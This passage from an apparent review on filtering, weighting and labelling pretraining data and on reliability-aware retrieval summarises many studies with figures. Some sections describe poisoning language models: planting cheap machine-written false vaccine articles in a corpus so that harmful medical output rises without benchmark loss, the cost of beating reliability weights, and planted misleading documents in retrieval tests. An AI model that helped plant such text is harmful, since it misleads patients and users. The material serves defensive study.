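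In the study's experiments, researchers compared a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs with the 10% that a standard filter kept. When the model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set gave accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher. Past 450 million, by which time the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered set was better.

Training on good text many times can also work better than training once on fresh, mediocre text. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with the dataset it was filtered from, which is ten times larger and had been cleaned only with simple rules. At several budgets, ten passes over the filtered data produced better results than one pass over the larger dataset. This required increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero and makes it harder for the model to memorize individual texts.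 In their largest models, doubling weight decay raised the score for ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much filtered text scored 0.550, so repeated text was still less useful than new text of the same quality. Fang and colleagues expect that looser filtering would work better if data became much scarcer than computing power.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested that extreme case. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it seemed to help, then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually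 did best with no filter.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the team supplied 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. With larger samples, the unfiltered text took longer to catch up. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to do better than it did on the version cleaned by simple rules, but about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample.

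Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake the rule-cleaned version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The estimate is very uncertain because the full archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They expect filtering to remain important where computing power is limited.

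Large models even learned from text whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within extra web pages and added these pages to the sample. With up to several shuffled pages for every normal one, a model with 330 million parameters ended up predicting normal text better than it did without them. This is probably because shuffled text still contains information about which words occur together. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "Paris" and "France". Smaller models got worse, perhaps because they could not learn to treat the shuffled pages separately.

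Repetition of the filtered text seems to explain most of the link between computation and the best cut-off. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found no clear trend in experiments where that text never ran out. One of its appendices is headed "Optimal thresholds vary with compute", but it describes the results as relatively inconclusive once noise is taken into account.

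This makes it hard to turn a reliability grade into a training weight. If the weight is meant to maximize test scores, the best value for a mediocre page depends on how much other text the developer has and how long the training run is, neither of which affects the page's reliability.

### Removing noise or finding good text

In a study first released in 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford found evidence against the common assumption among developers that a filter works by selecting text similar to the good set. They trained small models on web text filtered with several good sets and cut-offs. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on an easy version of ARC, but it often made them worse at predicting the text of the good set itself. With two of the good sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good set worse than models trained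 on unfiltered text.

The ratio G / W explains how this can happen. In the invented example above, news made up a tenth of the good set, but a strict cut-off removed all the news. A model trained on the remaining text would be bad at predicting that tenth, because the filter had in effect filtered the good set too. Nait Saada and colleagues saw the same effect when they divided one good set into ten parts by quality score. As they made the filter stricter, their models steadily got better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring part, which looked most like ordinary web text.

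They then tested whether filtered text could be better than the good set. Good sets are normally too small to train a model on, so they built a large one by filtering web text against a collection of AI-written answers and keeping the top 20%. They used this as the good set for a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the large good set. Because the large good set was itself loosely filtered web text, the experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection that people had checked.

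Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of filtering is removing bad text. Some of their evidence relies on a definition of quality they propose, under which one dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. Clean text can pass this test because models learn more efficiently from it. The definition mostly worked when the team scrambled documents to make the text worse, but it did not agree with quality scores. When the team divided web text into bands by score, models trained on average bands did better, in this sense, than models trained on either the bottom 30% or the top 5%. The scores were therefore useful for identifying the worst text but not the best.

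*From Data to Device* (2026), a German study of a small model for phones, supports the idea that much of the benefit of filtering comes from removing junk. It reports that text rejected by simple rules gave the worst results, and that applying those rules alone produced a considerable gain.

Removing noise probably explains only part of the improvement in test scores. In the Apple and Oxford experiments, scores mostly kept rising even at very strict cut-offs, when most of the obvious junk must already have been removed. Another likely reason is that popular good sets resemble the tests. The instruction and Reddit examples, for instance, include questions with clear answers, much like exam questions. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that no good set was best for every test. If the highest filter scores mostly reflect similarity to exam questions, developers have little reason to treat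 them as a measure of reliability.

### Style and length

An experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggests how much presentation alone can raise a score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the content. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia filters rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

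Their paper is inconsistent about how many pages would newly pass the FineWeb-Edu filter. The abstract gives about 7%, while the main text gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and over 7% for one of the Nvidia filters. The paper's table of results lists only average scores, so it doesn't show which figure is correct. The main text is more likely to be right because it gives a separate figure for each filter.

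Some of the increase may be deserved, since a clearer page can teach better. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students score 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model whose ratings train such filters. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's, so the filters seem to learn from scores that are too high. But the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, and the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

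Classifiers can also learn accidental features of a good set. One of the good sets that Nait Saada and colleagues used consisted of fairly short texts, and the classifier learned to give short documents high scores. Removing the shortest texts from the good set did not solve the problem until the team also chose shorter web pages as the contrasting examples.

The same thing could easily happen to a filter based on medical grades. A developer might train a classifier with highly rated GRADE reviews as good examples and low-rated ones as bad examples. High ratings are more common for questions with many large trials, so the classifier might learn to give higher scores to text that mentions certain drugs and diseases, or that uses reviewers' standard phrases for expressing confidence. An advertisement that copied those phrases would then score well. Matching the two groups by subject, length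 and style would help, but the developer would have to think of every such feature in advance.

### Filtering and factual accuracy

Whether filtering makes a model more accurate depends on which pages it removes. Take all the pages that answer a certain question, and let p be the share that answer it correctly. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct pages and a fraction b of the incorrect ones, the share of correct pages afterwards is

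new p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

This is the same as multiplying the odds of a correct page by a/b. Mohri and colleagues derive an equivalent result by assuming that a well-trained model answers in proportion to the relevant examples in its training data. The filter raises the share of correct pages if a is larger than b. If the two are equal, the share stays the same, however strict the filter is.

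If only 30% of the pages about a supposed remedy are correct, and a filter keeps 20% of the correct pages and 10% of the incorrect ones, correct pages make up 46% of what remains. The model is still trained on more incorrect pages than correct ones. To reverse a popular mistake, a filter would have to separate the two better than this. The same calculation works for reliability weights, with the average weights of correct and incorrect pages replacing the shares the filter keeps. The ratio of those two averages is therefore a natural measure of how good a weighting scheme is.

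None of the filtering studies above measured this ratio for a quality filter. Mohri and colleagues came closest by estimating p for exam questions. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.8 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. The balance was at least as favorable in astronomy and college biology, and in world religions they found no contradicting documents.

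Those figures imply that at least 92% of the pages that took a side were right. Even a perfect filter could improve only slightly on that, and a filter that removed most of the relevant pages might do harm. But exam questions tend to have settled answers, and the team chose subjects whose rare keywords made pages easy to find. They describe their check as very brief and expect models trained on unfiltered text to learn some inaccuracies. For example, in the months after the vinegar trial, pages reporting a large weight loss probably outnumbered pages that questioned it.

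Higher MMLU scores are only indirect evidence that a filter favors accurate pages. A model that rises from 33% to 37% answers more questions correctly, but a filter can produce that gain by making exam subjects a larger part of the training text, even if it keeps accurate and inaccurate pages at the same rate. Aynetdinov and colleagues also report that models trained repeatedly on filtered German text gave more correct answers after being tuned as assistants. That improvement could likewise come from more accurate text or from a different mix of subjects. A more direct experiment would use questions that many web pages answer incorrectly, count the correct and incorrect pages before and after filtering, and compare the answers of models trained on the filtered and unfiltered text.

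Even accurate training text doesn't guarantee the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of filtering text for fine-tuning, a shorter training stage after pretraining. One removed claims that outside documents did not support, and the other removed claims that the model itself seemed to rate as unlikely to be true. The second method left more claims without outside support, but models trained on its output wrote more factual text when checked against the same documents. A plausible reason is that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned trains it to make up claims. The result may not carry over to pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge.

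## Weighting and labelling documents during pretraining

A quality filter keeps or drops each document. Developers can also keep a document but change what the model learns from it, by weighting it more or less than others or by labelling its source. Weighting is useful only if the balance of true and false text about a subject affects a model's later output on that subject, and several recent experiments suggest that it does.

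### How false text changes a model's answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false claims about vaccines in a training corpus of 100 billion tokens. They replaced a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, with 2,000 articles that a language model had written for about $5. A model trained on this corpus produced 4.8% more harmful medical text than one trained on the original. Its scores on standard medical benchmarks were no lower, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

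The 0.001% figure probably makes models look more fragile than they are, because 2,000 articles can be a large share of what a corpus contains about one claim.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the effect of that share using text he fully controlled. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% to the correct solution and 41% to all the possible wrong ones combined. When the errors all followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, the correct solution got 49%, so the model did not favour it.

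The difference seems to come from predictability, since the model can't predict from a problem which random error will follow but can predict a consistent false rule as easily as a true one. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov also argued that the preference for truth grows as the false rules get more complicated, but he withdrew this claim after better measurements showed no such trend. In a differently built test, one consistent false rule did lose some probability to the truth, and he has no explanation for this.

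Popular misconceptions resemble a consistent false rule more than random errors. The newspaper articles about apple cider vinegar, for example, all reported the same trial and the same weight loss. When errors are consistent, the model mostly favors the more frequent answer. Krestnikov varied the share of solutions that followed a false rule and tested which solution to each new problem his smallest model rated as more likely.

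| Share of training solutions that were false | Problems on which the model preferred the false solution |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

These results are the best argument for reliability weights. If weighting a document has the same effect as changing how often it appears, then cutting the weight of the false solutions to a quarter would turn an 80:20 split into an even one, and the preference for false solutions should fall from 90% to about 53%. Consistent false rules also went uncorrected in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Those models are tiny and were trained on artificial problems, and a larger model that can check a claim against everything else it has learned might do better.

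A model that has learned a false statement does not always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight models further training with 1,000 false statements per fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. In a card game, the models then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cards. False picks were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after matching training on true statements. But some models that gave the right capital when asked directly still made wrong picks in the game.

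Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions and 1 after neutral text. Models often failed to reproduce the inflated number but still repeated the arson story, so a developer who tested a weighting scheme only by asking for the number would miss much of the misinformation.

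### Weighted sampling and weighted loss

Engineers can apply a weight in two ways. In weighted sampling, they draw documents at random, and the chance of drawing document d is its share of the total weight:

P(d) = w_d / Σ_j w_j

With weighted loss, developers train the model on every document equally often and multiply each document's loss by its weight. If one document has a weight of 3 and another has a weight of 1, sampling would train the model on the first three times as often, whereas weighted loss would give the first about three times as much effect on the parameters each time it is used.

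Weighted loss and sampling push the parameters in the same direction on average. If g_d is the adjustment that document d alone would produce, the average adjustment under sampling is Σ_d P(d)·g_d, which is the weighted-loss adjustment divided by the total weight. However, processing a document with a weight of 0.1 takes as much computing as processing one with a weight of 1, so weighted loss uses a lot of computing on text that barely affects training. Sampling, which *Olmo 3* used for its best pages, avoids that waste but loses some of the benefit because it repeats documents.

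Weighted loss has one advantage that matters for reliability. Engineers can replace the document's weight with a separate one for each token t:

loss = Σ_d Σ_t w_{d,t} · (−log p_{d,t})

They could then give a newspaper article full weight and the readers' comments below it a tenth of that, or reduce the weight of one doubtful paragraph without changing the rest of the page. Sampling can't do this unless someone first splits the page into separate documents.

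### Multiplying signals of trust

Neither formula says where the weights should come from. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, propose calculating them from four factors, each between 0 and 1:

w = q × v × r × T

- q is consistency. It is high when a sample would change the model's parameters in much the same way as the samples most similar to it.
- v is verification. Suggested values are 0.80 to 0.90 for a peer-reviewed publication, 0.20 to 0.30 for something only its author vouches for, and 0.05 to 0.10 for something flagged or retracted.
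- r is the contributor's reputation. An established contributor with a good record gets 0.70 to 0.90, and a newcomer gets 0.30 to 0.50.
- T is freshness, which falls with age at a rate that depends on the field.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus address the same question. A true claim appears in 100 peer-reviewed papers by established authors, and a false one in 900 unverified pages by newcomers. With q and T set to 1, each paper might have a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and each page a weight of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The papers then weigh 68 in total and the pages 90, so the true claim's share rises from 10% of the documents to 68/158, or 43%, of the total weight.

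That is a large improvement, but the false claim still has the majority. Each paper has 6.8 times the weight of a page, and would need more than nine times to give the true claim the majority. Marking the false pages as retracted or flagged would be enough, because with v at 0.05, each page's weight drops to 0.02 and the true claim reaches 79%. But someone would have to know which pages are false, and a developer who knew that could remove them instead.

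The example also separates true and false documents by source more cleanly than real data would. Suppose half of the 100 true documents come from newcomers and a tenth of the 900 false ones come from established, peer-reviewed authors. The true documents then have a total weight of 39 and the false ones 142, so the true claim gets only 22% of the weighted text.

Weights of this size are also a weak defense against planted text. If the planted articles in Alber and colleagues' corpus had a weight of 0.10 and every other document had a weight of 0.68, an attacker could restore the original effect by planting 6.8 times as many articles. At the same price per article, that would cost $34 instead of $5. Getting that many articles past a developer's other filters would be harder than paying for them.

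The consistency factor could make things worse when false claims outnumber true ones. In the example, the 900 pages agree with each other, so a method that rewards agreement may favor them over the 100 papers. Voting schemes that estimate the reliability of websites from how often they agree have the same weakness.

Freshness is also hard to set, because parts of the same document can go out of date at different rates. Zahn and colleagues use the formula T = e^(−δ × age). They suggest a δ of 0.01 for established science, which halves a document's weight every 70 years, and at least 0.5 for news, which halves it every 1.4 years or less. After five years, a 2021 report on antibody drugs for Covid would keep 95% of its weight at a δ of 0.01 and 8% at 0.5. Neither rate fits, because omicron made the report outdated for new patients within months but left it accurate about earlier variants.

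#### What the experiments found

Zahn and colleagues tested ANML on five standard datasets of 178 to 32,561 samples, such as chemical measurements of wines and images of handwritten digits. They trained small neural network classifiers, not language models. They made 30% of the training labels wrong and simulated the verification and reputation scores. In most tests they kept the 70% of samples with the highest weights and dropped the rest, instead of using weighted sampling. In the example above, that rule would keep all 100 true documents and 600 of the false ones, so the true claim's share would rise only from 10% to 14%.

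In the main test, on the wine data, treating all samples alike gave an error rate of 26%. Krum, an existing method that selects samples by consistency alone, reduced it to 12.4%, and adding verification and reputation reduced it to 4.6%. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On the largest dataset, of census records, the error rate fell from 17.7% with Krum to 17.3% with the added signals, though for this test the team averaged the signals instead of multiplying them.

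Those results depend on the trust scores correlating with data quality. When the team replaced the scores with random numbers, the product made up to 85% more errors than Krum. Its error rate was then 21.4%, probably still slightly better than treating all samples alike. The product beat Krum only once the correlation between the trust scores and true data quality reached about 0.5.

Medical grades may fall short of the 0.5 threshold. In the 150 updated Cochrane reviews that Djulbegovic and colleagues examined, the correlation between having the top GRADE rating and keeping the same result after the update works out to about 0.2. The comparison is rough because all of those findings came from systematic reviews, and it is surely easier to tell a good review from an advertisement than to predict which good reviews will last. The threshold also comes from a single dataset. Still, a developer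 should measure how well a set of grades predicts accuracy before using them to weight data.

Multiplying scores is risky because their errors compound. If two scores are each half of what they should be, their product is a quarter of what it should be. Zahn and colleagues recommend converting the signals to a common scale and averaging them instead. With a correlation of 0.3, the product made 31% more errors than Krum, while the average made 8% fewer. But averaging doesn't protect against people who fake their credentials. In one test where many contributors of bad data had faked high scores, the average had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for Krum. A second version of ANML avoided this problem by ignoring the trust scores whenever they didn't correlate with consistency.

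One experiment supports grading sources. The team divided the digit images among ten contributors and corrupted the data from four of them. When the wrong labels were easy to spot, judging each image separately worked nearly as well as judging contributors. When they were hard to spot, judging images cut errors by 17% and judging contributors cut them by 88%, because many small signs of corruption add up across one contributor's data. Judging contributors works only if a bad source is bad throughout, unlike the publisher of the vinegar trial.

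Consistency would be very hard to calculate for a whole pretraining corpus because the method compares every sample with every other. The 3.87 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus would make about 7.5 quintillion pairs. Zahn and colleagues suggest approximations but have not tested them. Multiplying verification and reputation takes little compute, but most web pages come with neither.

### Weights tuned by results

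Most developers who weight their data do not try to measure trust. They try different mixtures of sources and keep the one that produces the best model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *DoReMi*, using the Pile, a corpus made up of 22 sources. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the standard mixture.
2. Train a second small model while adjusting the mixture. Whenever the second model predicts a source worse than the reference model does, raise that source's share.
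3. Average the shares over the second model's training and use them to train a large model.

The gap between the two models' losses on a source is its excess loss, with negative gaps counted as zero. The adjustment in the second step is

new share ∝ old share × e^(η × excess loss)

where η sets the speed of change, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. A source gains share if the model still has something to learn from it. It loses share if both small models find it equally easy, or equally hard.

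| Source | Standard share | DoReMi share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| PubMed Central (medical and biological papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers, mostly before peer review) | 10.5% | 0.4% |

DoReMi cut PubMed Central's share by a factor of 23 and raised the share of general web pages more than fivefold, although weighting these sources by reliability would surely have put PubMed Central well above web pages. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was on average 6.5 percentage points more accurate on five tests than a model trained on the standard mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in less than half the training steps. It even got better at predicting text from the sources that had lost share, perhaps because it had improved at predicting text in general.

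The tests covered general question answering and language, not medicine, so they don't show whether the model gave worse medical answers because it had seen so few medical papers. A model could also predict a paper's text well without being able to assess whether its conclusion is right.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) relied more on human judgment to set weights. They collected eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents and discussion forums. They trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources and used the models' benchmark scores to decide by hand how much of each source to include. The best sources could appear up to six times in the training data. Two models with 7 billion parameters, trained on this mix, performed about as well as older models trained on unlicensed text with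 similar amounts of computing.

Kandpal and colleagues did check whether their sources were reliable about licensing. People often repost copyrighted work under a false open license, so the team excluded several collections whose license information it didn't trust. It also checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand. A developer could check sources for accuracy in a similar way, although a medical claim is much harder to verify than a license.

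Tuning by results has an advantage over formulas like ANML's because nobody has to guess whether a peer-reviewed paper should get a weight of 0.85 or 0.6. But the weights are only as good as the tests used to choose them. Developers who want a model to answer disputed questions accurately could tune the mixture against a set of such questions with verified answers, though neither team did this.

### Labelling sources instead of weighting them

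A source label leaves every document at full weight and lets the model learn which sources are useful. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provided early evidence that models can do this. They trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many facts the models stored. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, each repeated 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most never appeared and the model could learn almost nothing about any of them.

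The junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. They suggested that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose in real training data.

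However, the people in this experiment were all invented, and the "useful" biographies differed from the junk only in how often they appeared. By that standard, a false claim that a website repeated a hundred times would count as useful. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model concentrate on text repeated often enough to learn. This would help with reliability only if reliable sources also repeat themselves more.

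Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing trust in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. Some training texts defined an alias, for instance by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and others contained questions and answers about it. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. If the Cleopatra definition had the first tag, for example, the answers would describe "xyz" as a queen.

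The team then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without any questions and answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had apparently learned to absorb more from one source than from another, based only on how accurate each had been. The effect was stronger in larger models and when the tag was a more dependable sign of accuracy.

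The effect was small, though, and the team fine-tuned an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters instead of pretraining one. When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this.

The model also could not check the definitions against the real world. A source counted as reliable if it fitted the rest of the training text. On a subject where most of the web is wrong, a model trained this way might learn to treat sites that repeat the common mistake as reliable.

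### Web addresses as labels

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests labels on real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model reads the label but is not trained to predict it, which amounts to a token weight of zero. The last 10% of training omits the labels so that the model learns to work without them.

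A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. MeCo also helped models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and worked with three web datasets. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science but fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points on three tests of everyday and social reasoning. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so some of these differences may be noise.

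Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA is the most relevant to reliability, as it asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But training on 240 billion tokens without labels raised it to 37.8%, so the labels may have helped mainly by making training more efficient.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each website name with its own random string, and the average score was again 56.7%. The benefit must therefore have come from knowing which documents belonged together, not from recognizing a name like Wikipedia. Short topic labels written by a language model worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", were less useful, at 56.2%.

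A developer using reliability labels wouldn't need to explain to the model what "high certainty" means, since the model can learn from the documents what each label goes with. But two or four grades would sort the web into a few very large groups, and coarse labels helped less than detailed ones in the experiment. The experiment also gives no reason to think that grouping documents by reliability would work better than grouping them by website or topic.

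#### When labels do not help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and labelled nine in ten documents throughout training. The labels were full web addresses, educational quality scores, or the page's topic and format. They then tested the models without labels, both with no worked examples in the prompt and with five, and averaged the scores across nine tests.

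| Label during training | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Only the web address helped, and only when the prompt contained examples. With those examples, a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without labels on 100 billion. Adding the quality score to the address made the model slightly worse than one trained without labels. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule, with labels for the first 90% of training and none afterwards, and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences from MeCo in data, models and test software could explain this.

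The failure of the quality score is discouraging, because a reliability grade would be more like a quality score than a web address. Grades may still be worth trying, for two reasons. First, a classifier calculates the quality score from the text, so the model could work out most of what the label tells it by reading on, whereas a retraction or a GRADE rating adds new information. Second, FineWeb-Edu leaves out low-scoring pages, so the labels in this experiment distinguished good pages from slightly better ones. A label that separated sound medical pages from quackery might help more.

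Labels can also do harm. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found much worse damage in one case, even though half of the training text had no labels. They created 32 artificial grammars from five choices, each between two sets of rules. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices behind a sentence. The team then gave each model the start of a new sentence, without labels, and measured how often it finished the sentence grammatically.

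| Choices revealed by labels | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Models trained with detailed labels almost always failed on short prompts. Higuchi and colleagues think this is because a model trained with labels gets less practice at working out the type of text from the text itself. A longer prompt contains enough clues to make up for this, which fits Fan and colleagues' finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt included examples. People often ask chatbots short questions, so this could matter in practice, although real language offers many more clues in a few words than an artificial grammar does.

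A label has a further limitation that a weight doesn't share. If the model gets no label with a question, its answer should reflect the average over all the sources it has read:

P(true answer) = Σ_s P(s) · P(true answer | s)

Here s runs over the labels, P(s) is the share of the relevant text that carries label s, and the last term is how often text with that label gives the true answer. In the earlier example, suppose the 100 true papers are labelled "high" and the 900 false pages "low". A model that had learned the labels perfectly would give the true answer every time after "high", but only 10% of the time with no label. Weighting the same documents raised that 10% to 43% without any change to the user's question. Labels could still change the unlabelled answer if the model learned to absorb more from some sources than others, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. The effects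 there were small, however, which suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on this.

Higuchi and colleagues found no clear harm on short prompts from revealing one of the five choices, which is a label with two possible values. A reliability label could also have two values, marking only whether the GRADE rating is "high". It would lose little, since nearly all of the predictive information in GRADE ratings comes from that distinction, and it would probably be safer than a more detailed label.

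## Ranking retrieved documents by reliability

Several retrieval systems take reliability into account, and three of them use levels from evidence pyramids. Most score higher than ordinary retrieval, but the experiments rarely show that the reliability grade caused the gain.

### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

Many retrieval systems turn the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. They then rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. The simplest way to add reliability is to multiply that similarity by a source prior, a number that developers fix in advance for each type of source:

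score = similarity × prior

Suppose someone asks whether vinegar helps with weight loss. A blog post promising quick results has a similarity of 0.80 to the query, and a pooled analysis of twelve trials, written in more technical language, has 0.55. On similarity alone, the blog post ranks first. If each similarity is multiplied by a reliability prior, 0.50 for blogs and 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, the blog post scores 0.40 and the pooled analysis 0.52, so the pooled analysis ranks first.

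The rule treats all peer-reviewed papers alike, however. If the retracted Lebanese trial has a similarity of 0.70, it scores 0.67 and beats both.

Similarity scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying one by a reliability prior doesn't give the chance that a document is both relevant and reliable. It would if the score were the chance of relevance, the prior were the chance of reliability, and the two were independent. Among the closest matches, similarity scores might differ by a factor of only 1.5, while priors between 0.30 and 0.95 can differ by a factor of more than three, so the type of source would largely decide the order.

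Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (July 2026) tested this rule on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They chose the priors by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Ten of the documents were plants that made false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system retrieved the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five.

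The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Documents counted as relevant if they were on the right topic, and a source prior contains no information about topic. The gain probably arose because most of the on-topic documents in this collection came from highly rated types of source. The test covered only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a model would have given better answers.

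The planted documents' share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14 over the ten questions. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Under this rule, a planted document can enter the top five only by passing a document with an even lower prior, so for the two questions where the share rose, planted user-generated text probably displaced harmless text from unknown or AI-generated sources.

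Even this small improvement depended on accurate metadata. Every planted document was labeled as user-generated or AI-generated, so the system could penalize it without evaluating its claims. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who could attach a better label would avoid the penalty. They did not test for statistical significance because they had so few questions.

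They also tried other priors on four of the questions. When the highest and lowest priors were 0.25 apart, the share of relevant documents rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80, so the exact values may not matter much once the gap is wide.

An optional step raises a document's prior when its three nearest neighbors have good priors. This could help an attacker, because planted text that imitates good sources will have good sources as neighbors. If an AI-generated document has three peer-reviewed neighbors, each with a similarity of 0.80, its prior rises from 0.30 to 0.53. The step did no harm on most test questions, but the collection was very small.

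### Letting sources vote

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, had already designed a system, RA-RAG, that estimates reliability instead of assuming it. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model answers the question separately from each source's documents, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. Another model checks whether those documents support the answer. If they don't, the system discards it.
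3. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, and each source votes for its answer with a weight based on its reliability.

The reliabilities come from a truth-discovery loop like the one in the museum example. With N sources, the vote of a source with reliability r has a weight of N × r − 1. A source that is right one time in N, as it would be if it guessed among N possible answers, therefore gets zero weight. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.7 gives 5.3. The ratio between them is 1.3, much smaller than the 2.6 that Bayes' rule gives for yes-or-no questions.

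Hwang and colleagues tested the system on nine artificial sources, each covering 60% of the questions. The good sources were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%. The table shows accuracy on one set of general-knowledge questions, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
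| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
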